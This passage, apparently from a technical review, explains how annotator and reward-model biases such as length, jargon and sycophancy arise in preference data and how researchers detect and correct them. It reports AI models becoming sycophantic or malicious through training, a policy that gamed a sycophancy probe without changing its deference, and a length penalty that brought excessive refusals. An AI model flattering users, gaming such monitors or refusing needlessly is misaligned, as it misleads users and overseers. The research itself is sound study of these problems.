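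Nobody knows whether half was the right amount, since a longer answer is sometimes better, so the researchers also checked how well each policy's implied scores predicted new votes. After ordinary DPO, the small model was 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, which suggests that it had learned the annotators' preference for length. Bias-adjusted DPO reduced this gap to 0–2 points for the small model, and from about 10 points to 3–5 for the larger one.

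The method's effect on formatting was also less clear. Annotators favoured responses with headings, lists and similar markup about as strongly as they favoured long ones, but ordinary DPO hardly changed how often the models used markup, so there was little increase to remove.

### What agreement scores measure

Researchers often report how much annotators agree as evidence that labels are reliable. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two annotators, corrects for chance with the same formula as Goel and colleagues' similarity score for models, but works out the expected agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators. In the example with five annotators, annotator 5 agrees with each of the others on 80 of the 100 comments. One of the two marks 40% of comments toxic and the other 60%, so chance alone would produce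 48% agreement:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.62

Kappa is the same whether annotator 5 is the only one with the habit or the only one without it. Removing annotator 5 raises agreement to 100% in both cases, but in the second case all the remaining annotators have the habit.

A low agreement score can indicate unclear instructions, carelessness or a question with several reasonable answers. A score can also be low because a label is rare. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had people record which details papers on language processing reported about their annotators. So few papers gave annotators' nationality that a few disagreements made alpha negative for that question. The researchers warn against interpreting the negative value as substantial disagreement.

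### Diverse pools of annotators

A more varied group of annotators can reveal a hidden habit. If one group marks dialect comments toxic and another doesn't, a developer can measure the difference. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite evidence that annotators' demographics affect which texts they find offensive, and that their social and political attitudes affect what they label sexist. But the difference doesn't show which group is right, and groups with different backgrounds may still share a habit if they all follow the same instructions.

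A diverse pool of annotators doesn't necessarily protect the policy either. In the experiment with signatures, the 60 simulated annotators belonged to three groups of 20, and one group leaned slightly against Black-coded names. Ordinary DPO still produced policies that chose those names about 99% of the time, because the pool as a whole favoured them. Giving more weight to groups whose votes the policy fitted poorly removed only 11–18% of the shift for Black-coded names, and 4–8% for women's names, which all three groups favoured.

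### How often papers describe their annotators

Readers usually have little information to judge whether a group of annotators might share a habit. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in major language-processing conferences and journals. On a test set of 72 tasks, the model matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79.2%).

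| Detail | Share of tasks that reported it |
|---|---|
| How researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines available to readers | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

The figure for expertise includes many tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. The share of tasks with information on annotators' age rose from 0.8% in 2018–2021 to 7.3% in 2022–2025, and the share with information on their gender rose from 1.0% to 8.3%. Of the 1,901 tasks from the later period, 1,103 had no agreement statistic, although some of these had only one annotator or involved free writing, where the usual statistics don't apply.

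Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, where annotators' backgrounds matter most, did not report more about their annotation overall than other papers. Evaluations of model outputs gave less detail than papers that created datasets. Reporting was already improving before a major conference checklist asked about annotation in 2022, and improved more slowly afterwards. These rates may be too high for the field as a whole, because the researchers searched for papers that mentioned human annotation in their title or abstract. A missing detail also doesn't mean that a paper's researchers failed to train or check their annotators.

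Comparing annotators requires a record of which annotator gave each label, which even a full description of the group doesn't provide. *BA-DPO* describes MultiPref as one of the few public preference datasets with such a record. The paper recommends treating both annotator identifiers and estimated biases as personal data, which gives dataset makers a reason to be careful about releasing them.

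## Testing for a suspected habit

To find a habit that most annotators share, a developer needs information that the labels don't contain. One way to get it is to change only one property of an input and check whether the label, reward or output changes as it should.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to test examples, usually ones that change the correct answer. In one visual reasoning example, a sentence correctly describes two chow dogs as face to face in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false. A model that answered "true" because of a clue in the rest of the sentence would still answer "true", which is now wrong. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent only if it gets all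 of them right.

The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table shows scores in per cent for five of them.

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Sets with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Sentences about pairs of photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
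| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| Attaching phrases in a sentence (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited examples were not much harder for people. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on them than on the originals.

The last row shows the kind of fault that ordinary tests miss. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase describes the talks. If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the final phrase describes the demanding. The parser seldom got both versions right, although the same type of parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark. It relied mainly on the verb, noun and preposition and ignored the words after the preposition.

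Experts can write a contrast set without suspecting a particular shortcut, but they must decide which skills to test. A shortcut that none of their edits disturbs will go unnoticed, so a good result can't show that a model has no bad habits. Most edits took one to three minutes. At that rate, 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours.

### Clues that editors leave behind

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit about 2,400 film reviews to reverse their sentiment while avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The table shows the accuracy of a simple word-based classifier and of BERT.

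| Training reviews | Word-based: original / revised | BERT: original / revised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% / 91.2% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7% / 87.3% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

The word-based classifier had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. Workers kept such words when they reversed a review's sentiment, so the words did not predict sentiment in the combined data.

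Kaushik and colleagues also had workers revise SNLI's sentence pairs. When workers changed the premise so that the label changed, a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 15.4%, well below chance, because the clues in the unchanged hypotheses now predicted the wrong labels.

Editors also have habits. The classifier trained only on revised reviews did very well on other revised reviews but poorly on originals, so the revisions must have contained their own clues. For instance, when workers made a review positive, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model may therefore do badly on edited text partly because the text is unusual. The problem was smaller for the sentence pairs, where BERT barely beat always guessing the more common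 type.

Edits can also be too narrow. According to *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), edited data are less useful for training when several features legitimately indicate the answer but editors change only a few of them. Workers may do this if they rely on simple patterns.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, compared a model's internal activity on sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was" followed by "great", "okay" or "awful". They expected unintended differences between the sentences to average out in a large and varied enough collection. That is reasonable for accidental differences, but not for a side effect that recurs in every wording change.

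### Five attributes in reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used controlled pairs to test reward models for five suspected habits: favouring length, structure (such as lists), jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote an answer to a question, rewrote it to add one of these attributes, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, a method from *RATE* (2024). If they had compared a rewrite with the original answer, a reward model might have favoured the rewrite for some other change that GPT-4o tends to make.

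Four reward models were tested on 100 pairs of answers for each attribute, and three people judged every pair. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, more than twice the 20.9% rate for people, although a rate near 50% might look unbiased without that comparison. Three language models acting as judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

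The labels used to train the reward models explain some of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, the structured response won 65.5% of the time when the other was unstructured, and the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none. But people who judged the controlled pairs tended to disfavour the attributes (average correlation −0.12), whereas a reward model tended to favour them (+0.36).

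Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training comparisons in which neither response had a given attribute and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these new comparisons per attribute, sometimes mixed with ordinary examples. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Attribute | How often reward models chose it | How often they disagreed with most people |
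|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Agreement | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Only the first two changes in disagreement are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The last two rows suggest overcorrection. The reward models originally chose structured answers about as often as people did, and agreeable answers less often, so there was no excess to remove. The new comparisons penalised both attributes anyway, because the response with the attribute always lost.

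The rewrites probably changed more than one thing. In the researchers' example of added length, the rewrite of a plain sentence about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, a claim about cortisol and phrases such as "muscular fortification". A reward model could respond to the extra information or the jargon instead of the length. The appendix's instruction for removing structure is to remove agreeable language instead, though this may be a copying error.

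The human votes are also an imperfect standard. Individual judges sided with the majority between 72% and 86% of the time, depending on the attribute. People were split almost evenly between the more and less agreeable answers, so even a reward model that always chose the less agreeable one would differ from their choices on about half the pairs.

### Experts, outcomes and new instructions

Controlled pairs show what influences a model or an annotator, but deciding whether it should have that influence requires a standard from outside the original labels. For vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions about language-processing research. Most crowd workers couldn't judge the answers, so three of the researchers did. They had the necessary knowledge, but they also knew what the study was about, which may have made them look harder for vagueness.

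Sometimes a later event shows whether an annotator was right. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist read a scan correctly, and running a program shows whether it works. These checks don't depend on annotators' opinions, but they may cover only some cases. Doctors mostly order biopsies when a scan looks suspicious, so if radiologists share a habit of reading a certain kind of tumour as normal, few biopsies will expose it.

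A developer can also randomly assign annotators to receive different instructions for the same items. Sap and colleagues did something similar when they told some workers the likely dialect of a tweet. A difference between the groups shows that the instructions or information affected the labels, but not which group was right. Annotators may also overcompensate if the new instructions warn them about a habit. To design this kind of test, the developer must already suspect a cause. Experts can relabel a sample without that suspicion, as long as the sample contains enough of the affected inputs.

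### An audit of 300 labels

A random sample often contains too few. Suppose 1% of the comments in a dataset are in a dialect. Annotators mislabel 60% of these, and they mislabel 5% of all other comments at random. The overall error rate is

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.55%

Without the habit it would be 5%. If experts check 300 comments at random, they should find about 17 errors instead of 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. The sample will contain about three dialect comments on average, and there is a 5% chance that it contains none:

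0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Sampling by attribute makes the habit obvious. The second row of the table is for a hypothetical program that flags 90% of dialect comments but also wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| Source of the 300 comments | Expected dialect comments | Expected errors | Expected errors without the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 3 | 17 | 15 |
| Comments flagged by the program | 46 | 40 | 15 |
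| Dialect comments only | 300 | 180 | 15 |

Even the rough program is enough to reveal a problem, although only 15% of the comments it flags are in the dialect. Experts would need to check around 92 dialect comments to estimate the error rate on them to within about 10 percentage points, and finding that many by random sampling would mean checking about 9,200 comments.

A sample of 30 dialect comments would contain about 18 errors instead of 1.5, so the same 300 checks could cover ten suspected attributes. The developer has to think of those attributes first, though partial-input baselines and automatic searches of preference data can suggest some. Reserving some checks for a random sample also makes sense, because it can reveal common problems that nobody suspected. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer has to weight each group by its share of the dataset, since the audit deliberately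 overrepresents unusual comments.

### Words that predict a label

Other tests screen a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, assume that in a task requiring real understanding of language, no single word should give away the answer. The word "amazing" can appear in a hostile review if the writer is being sarcastic. Under this assumption, examples that contain a given word should be evenly divided among the labels. The researchers measure departures from that with

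z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a particular label, and p₀ is the expected share, which is one third for SNLI's three labels. Because they tested 28,000 words, they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5, to avoid flagging words by chance.

Suppose one word appears in 10,000 examples, 36% of them neutral. Its z is 5.7, so the test flags it. Another word appears in only 20 examples, 60% of them neutral. Its z is 2.5, which could be chance. Ranking words by strength of association alone would put the second word first. In SNLI, the test flagged many words with weak but reliable associations, including "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" and "near" for entailment.

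These weak associations seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues took a language model trained on SNLI and gave it single words instead of full sentences. On average, the model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. However, one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may be different in a full sentence.

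The paper also shows how a slight habit creates such a pattern. Suppose there are two labels, and whenever a word would appear with the first, the writer has a probability r of discarding the example and starting again. The share of the word's remaining examples with the second label is

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 10%, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more examples from the same writers won't bring the share back to 50%, but it will make the habit easier to detect. The word's z should reach 5 after about 9,000 appearances.

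Whoever runs the test has to choose what kind of feature to count, but doesn't have to suspect a habit. The test can't find clues that depend on combinations of words, so Feng and colleagues' dataset with six code words would pass. A flagged word also isn't always a sign of an annotator's habit, since people who write "amazing" about a film usually did like it.

The same statistics can show whether editing has removed a pattern. Gardner and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that edits should change the label about half the time, whichever words they alter. They then examined two of the earlier contrast sets. For a typical word in the yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label 43% of the time, and almost no words in the edited questions still predicted the label. In the film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words that predicted the label as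 the originals did.

### Predicting changes in character

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to check whether a dataset will make a model more sycophantic or malicious, which word counts can't show. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a character trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can find the direction from a plain-language description of the trait.

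To screen a training example, Chen and colleagues' method compares the response in the dataset with the one the model would have written itself:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, y is the training response to prompt x, y′ is the model's own response, and a is the average activation. A high value means the training response expresses the trait more than the model already does, so training on it should strengthen the trait. A version called the vector filter takes less compute because it leaves out the model's own response.

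In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues tested both versions on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect maths solutions. Training on this kind of data can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally reduced this effect, while training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more malicious than training on the full dataset.

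Both versions worked well when the training data resembled the conversations used for testing, as with medical advice. They were much less reliable on the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Methods that estimate each example's effect on the model's weights worked better there but took about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for projection difference and 57 for the vector filter.

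Kowal and colleagues also screened a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised a Qwen model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8.

A developer has to choose the trait in advance, and the score may depend on how a text is written. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two sets of training texts that implant the same seven false facts in different ways. Of eight persona vectors, only the one for sycophancy separated the two sets on every fact. The researchers found this difference hard to interpret and did not expect it to recur with texts written differently.

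*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes summarising a whole dataset's activations, then adding the summary to the activations of a model not yet trained on that dataset as it answers test questions, to see whether its behaviour changes. This method doesn't need a vector for each trait, but the test questions still have to cover the behaviour that matters.

### Sycophancy that screening missed

Screening can fail even when the developer knows what to look for, as with the preference data that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, that response was preferred just 10.6% of the time. A developer who checked only these labels would have expected training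 to reduce sycophancy. Instead, the model abandoned correct answers 32% of the time after training, up from 12%.

The researchers then tried a method similar to persona vectors. They measured how preference training had changed the model's activations on test questions and looked for comparisons whose preferred and rejected responses differed in the same direction. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 comparisons did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. The researchers conclude that the sycophancy came from slight differences spread across the whole dataset.

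The sycophancy of the models that wrote the responses predicted the result better. Across 15 training runs, about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy was explained by the ratio of the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred responses to that of the model that wrote the rejected ones. In the pairs responsible for most of OLMo 3's increase in sycophancy, the model that wrote the preferred responses was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the other. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%.

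## Removing a known habit

The most direct way to remove a known habit is to correct the labels, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed LMArena votes for unsafe answers. That doesn't work for an annotation artifact whose labels are all correct, and it is expensive when a habit affects much of a dataset. The other options are to change which examples the model learns from, how it learns from them, or what it is rewarded for. All of these have drawbacks, and it can be hard to tell whether a habit has been removed or replaced by another.

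### Filtering out predictable examples

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes examples that are too easy to predict. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a large set of pronoun puzzles. A language model first turns each example into a list of numbers. The algorithm trains simple classifiers on random portions of the data and records how often they correctly predict the label of each example left out. It removes the most predictable examples and repeats the process on the rest.

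An earlier version of adversarial filtering had to retrain a large model in every round. AFLite needs much less computation because it calculates the lists of numbers that represent the puzzles only once. However, the researchers discarded 6,000 of their 53,000 puzzles after using them to fine-tune the language model.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applied the filtering algorithm AFLite to existing datasets and reported that it can remove examples with artifacts nobody had identified. Earlier methods for natural language inference targeted known artifacts.

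But an example can be predictable and still be correctly labelled. In the hypothetical toxicity dataset, AFLite would rate the 600 mislabelled dialect comments as highly predictable and the 400 correctly labelled ones as unpredictable, so it would tend to keep the correct ones. Loss-based cleaning does the reverse. However, AFLite would also rate the other 9,000 comments as highly predictable, although all their labels are correct.

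Filtering out predictable examples can also concentrate random errors, which are hard to predict and so tend to remain. If 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong at random and the filter removes 5,000 correctly labelled examples, the error rate rises from 5% to 10%.

### Reweighting natural language inference examples

Reweighting keeps all the examples but gives more weight to those that go against the artifact. Zhang and colleagues used this weight for a sentence pair with hypothesis h and label y:

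w = 1 / P(y | h)

Here P(y | h) is the probability of the label given only the hypothesis. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "nobody", of which 90 are contradictions, 5 are neutral and 5 are entailments. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1.11 and each neutral or entailment example gets a weight of 20, so every label has a total weight of 100 and the word no longer predicts the label.

The researchers estimated P(y | h) with BERT, using cross-validation. Small errors in a low probability change the weight a lot, so they added a smoothing term ε:

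w = 1 / ((1 − ε) P(y | h) + ε)

The rare labels in the example get a weight of about 17 when ε is 0.01 and about 7 when ε is 0.1. The table shows the accuracy of a model that reads both sentences. "Strong" reweighting uses an ε of 0.01 for SNLI and 0.02 for MultiNLI, which brought a hypothesis-only model close to chance. "Light" reweighting uses an ε of 0.1.

| Trained on | Tested on | No reweighting | Strong | Light |
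|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 87.0% | 78.9% | 83.6% |
| SNLI | SICK | 52.1% | 52.7% | 53.5% |
| SNLI | JOCI | 45.6% | 46.2% | 47.8% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 56.7% | 57.2% | 58.4% |
| MultiNLI | JOCI | 41.2% | 48.6% | 48.8% |

SICK and JOCI are a better test of whether the model learned the task, because nobody wrote their hypotheses to fit a label. The largest gain was on JOCI after training on MultiNLI, whose clues are misleading on JOCI. Some of the accuracy lost on the original test sets had come only from using such clues. But strong reweighting on MultiNLI also lowered accuracy on the "hard" examples, where the hypothesis alone gives the wrong answer, from 66.2% to 62.2%, so it made the model somewhat worse at the task itself.

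Light reweighting gave better results in every row, although it left many of SNLI's clues in place. This is possibly because strong reweighting relies heavily on a few unusual examples. If one of them is unusual because its label is wrong, strong reweighting amplifies the error.

### A second model that absorbs the shortcut

In the product-of-experts method, two models learn together and the developer later discards one of them. One is a deliberately limited model that can learn little except the shortcut, such as a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. During training, the developer multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

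P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x, main model) × P(y | x, biased model)

Suppose the biased model, given an input containing "nobody", assigns contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. A main model that has learned nothing gives each label one third, so the normalised product of the two equals the biased model's prediction. If the correct label is contradiction, the loss is 0.11 and the main model learns little from the example. If it is entailment, the loss is 3.0, which pushes the main model to use the premise.

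For reward models, the main model's score and the biased model's score are added inside the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time, that preference corresponds to a one-point advantage in the total score. A biased model whose only input is length can account for the whole advantage, so the main model can score the answers equally. As in *BA-DPO*, however, the votes determine only the sum, so the biased model's score may also include credit for useful detail in longer answers.

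Shen and colleagues used this method against length bias in 2023. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that the resulting policy gave shorter answers than one trained with an ordinary reward model, and that human judges preferred it 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. GPT-4 and another automated judge also preferred it. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training data, and the study reported no margins of error.

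### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do well overall while failing on a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over models, the largest average loss of any group

If 95% of cows in a set of photographs are in pastures, a classifier that relies on the background will be right about most of them. When cows in deserts are treated as a separate group, the classifier's loss on that group is high, and training has to reduce it. The developer needs to know which group each training example belongs to, and the method's guarantee covers only those groups.

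Group DRO also relies on correct labels. In the example of the hypothetical toxicity classifier, the dialect comments are all harmless. If the developer treats them as one group, the loss for that group is still lowest when the classifier gives each comment a 60% chance of being toxic. If the developer separates the comments labelled toxic from those labelled harmless, the two groups' losses are −log p and −log(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of toxicity. The larger of the two losses is smallest at p = 0.5, so the classifier gives each harmless comment a 50% chance of being toxic.

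Preference training has the same problem when every group shares the habit, as the simulated raters in *BA-DPO* did.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting trains a model on prompts that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves out the instruction when the model is in use. The idea is that the instruction already makes the bad responses likely, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it. For example, if the instruction raises the probability of a response from 10% to 80%, the loss on that response falls from 2.3 to 0.22 before any training. The instruction plays a similar role to the biased model in a product of experts.

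*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested whether a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation, could prevent the broader malicious behaviour that training on insecure code can cause. During training, the prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. When later run without a system prompt, or with one describing it as helpful, honest and harmless, the model did not behave maliciously.

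The model had still learned the trait. The system prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even a prompt about writing secure code had an effect. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would therefore overestimate how much of the behaviour was gone.

A developer might use this against a rater habit by adding "agree with the user" to training prompts whose preferred responses are sycophantic. The insecure-code experiment doesn't show how well that would work, since raters' preferences are usually weaker and more mixed with good judgement. The developer would also have to know the habit well enough to describe it.

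### Penalising sycophancy in the reward

A developer can also subtract points for the unwanted trait without changing the preference data. The minimal penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived for agreement with false beliefs requires a way to detect that agreement. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, looked for a detector inside the reward model.

They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell sycophantic answers from others. The corrected reward is

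new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

They chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward between responses to the same prompt. The original reward therefore still had more influence.

A test of the penalty used feedback on about 300 poems. A model commented on each poem three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they really liked it, and once after they said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. Sycophancy was the difference between how often the feedback was more positive than the no-opinion comment when the user liked the poem and how often it was when the user disliked it. When the reward model UltraRM picked the best of up to 32 responses, sycophancy rose with the number of responses, but with the penalty it fell.

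A second reward model reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman didn't measure the quality of the selected feedback, so the penalty may have removed useful responses too.

Best-of-N can only pick from responses that the starting model writes, whereas reinforcement learning can train a policy to lower the probe's reading without losing the habit. *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a Stanford course report by Carneiro, describes a small experiment in which this happened. After Carneiro added a probe to the reward, the probe's reading fell more than one standard deviation below the starting model's, but a language model judging the responses found no significant change in deference. The experiment used one model and one task, and Carneiro doesn't conclude that probe penalties are generally a bad idea.

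### Five reward models and five biases

*One Bias After Another*, by Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and colleagues, tested which biases remain in strong reward models and which a linear correction can reduce. Four of the five models were close to the best available, and the fifth, based on DeBERTa, was older.

Instead of subtracting a penalty, the researchers removed a direction from the reward model's activations. To find the direction for length, for instance, they averaged the activations for long correct answers and for short correct answers and took the difference. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation for a response, the corrected activation is

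h − α (p · h) p

With α at 1, this removes everything in h that points along p. The reward model then scores the response from what is left.

| Bias | Before correction | After linear correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | All five treated long and short correct answers differently | Smaller gap, without loss of accuracy on short answers |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Smaller penalty for hedging in all five |
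| Position | Results varied by 2–28% with the position of the answer | Significantly less variation in three |
| Agreement with a wrong user | 24–63% of the time | No reduction without losing helpful agreement or other trade-offs |
| Style of particular language models | Weak correlations with reward in all five | Classed as too complex for a linear correction |

The length bias favoured long answers in the DeBERTa model but short ones in several newer models, sometimes so strongly that these models ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

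After correction for uncertainty, the reward models still preferred the direct version when they could identify the right answer, and preferred the hedged version when they were mistaken. At full strength, a related correction for stated confidence raised the correlation between one model's preferred confidence level and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, it did not affect the second model.

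The combined corrections for length, position and uncertainty lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the best model favoured it 24% of the time and the DeBERTa model 63%. Removing this bias is difficult because the reward models seem to represent agreement with a user in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong.

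Papadatos and Freedman's success with a linear probe doesn't necessarily conflict with this. They tested it on poems, which have no correct verdict, so their test could not show whether the method also reduced agreement with users who were right.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

The main objection to correcting one bias at a time comes from *Reward Bias Substitution*, which Fein and Lamparth also co-wrote. It argues that traits such as length, confidence and sycophancy are correlated, so removing the reward for one can increase another.

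They showed this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using one of the strong reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The table shows the average of four runs for each setting.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
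| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions without options | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence in trivia answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty worked as intended, but with the stronger penalty, the model also got many more trivia questions wrong while becoming slightly more confident. Its confidence became less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed them. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

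Lamparth and colleagues argue that models often write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications. A length penalty discourages those qualifications, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not check whether the policy had come to rely more on confidence to earn reward. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the fall in accuracy, so the penalty may have harmed the model's answers in some other way. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

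A 2025 study by Miao and colleagues offers some support. They applied a similar length penalty to three other models and found that quality still declined late in training. The remaining problem was excessive refusals, though they showed this only through examples.

### Why removing one bias changes another

The earlier formula for optimisation explains how this can happen. When optimisation is weak, the average of a trait changes by about β times the covariance between the trait and the reward, measured among the starting model's responses. Suppose the reward includes c points for each unit of length. Removing that part changes the trait by

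−β × c × Cov(trait, length)

If shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance between confidence and length is negative, so removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident. If longer answers tend to be better, removing that reward also lowers quality. The formula is exact at any strength when the traits follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them.

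This table applies the formula to four starting models, with β and c equal to 1 and every trait measured in standard deviations.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident too |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
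| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model and the correction are the same in every row. Only the starting model differs.

### What a fixed test set leaves out

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of responses. They might measure how often it ranks the better response first and whether its scores still depend on length. These results would be the same in all four rows of the table, because the audit responses and their scores are the same. Whether the correction succeeds depends on how traits correlate in the starting model's own responses, which the audit set doesn't contain.

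Lamparth and colleagues prove this for any score calculated from a fixed audit set, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in it. Adding more questions or traits to the set doesn't help. The proof assumes that the audit responses don't come from the starting model. If they do, a developer can in principle use them to predict the effects of optimisation, but the prediction becomes unreliable when training leads to responses that the starting model rarely writes.

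Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. A correction usually changes how widely the scores are spread, so it can strengthen or weaken optimisation without changing the result of a ranking test.

Audit sets are still useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on a standard test had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the reward models worked in best-of-N sampling, and 0.61 with how well they worked in reinforcement learning. Such a test can help a developer choose between reward models, but it can't confirm that a particular correction removed a bias.

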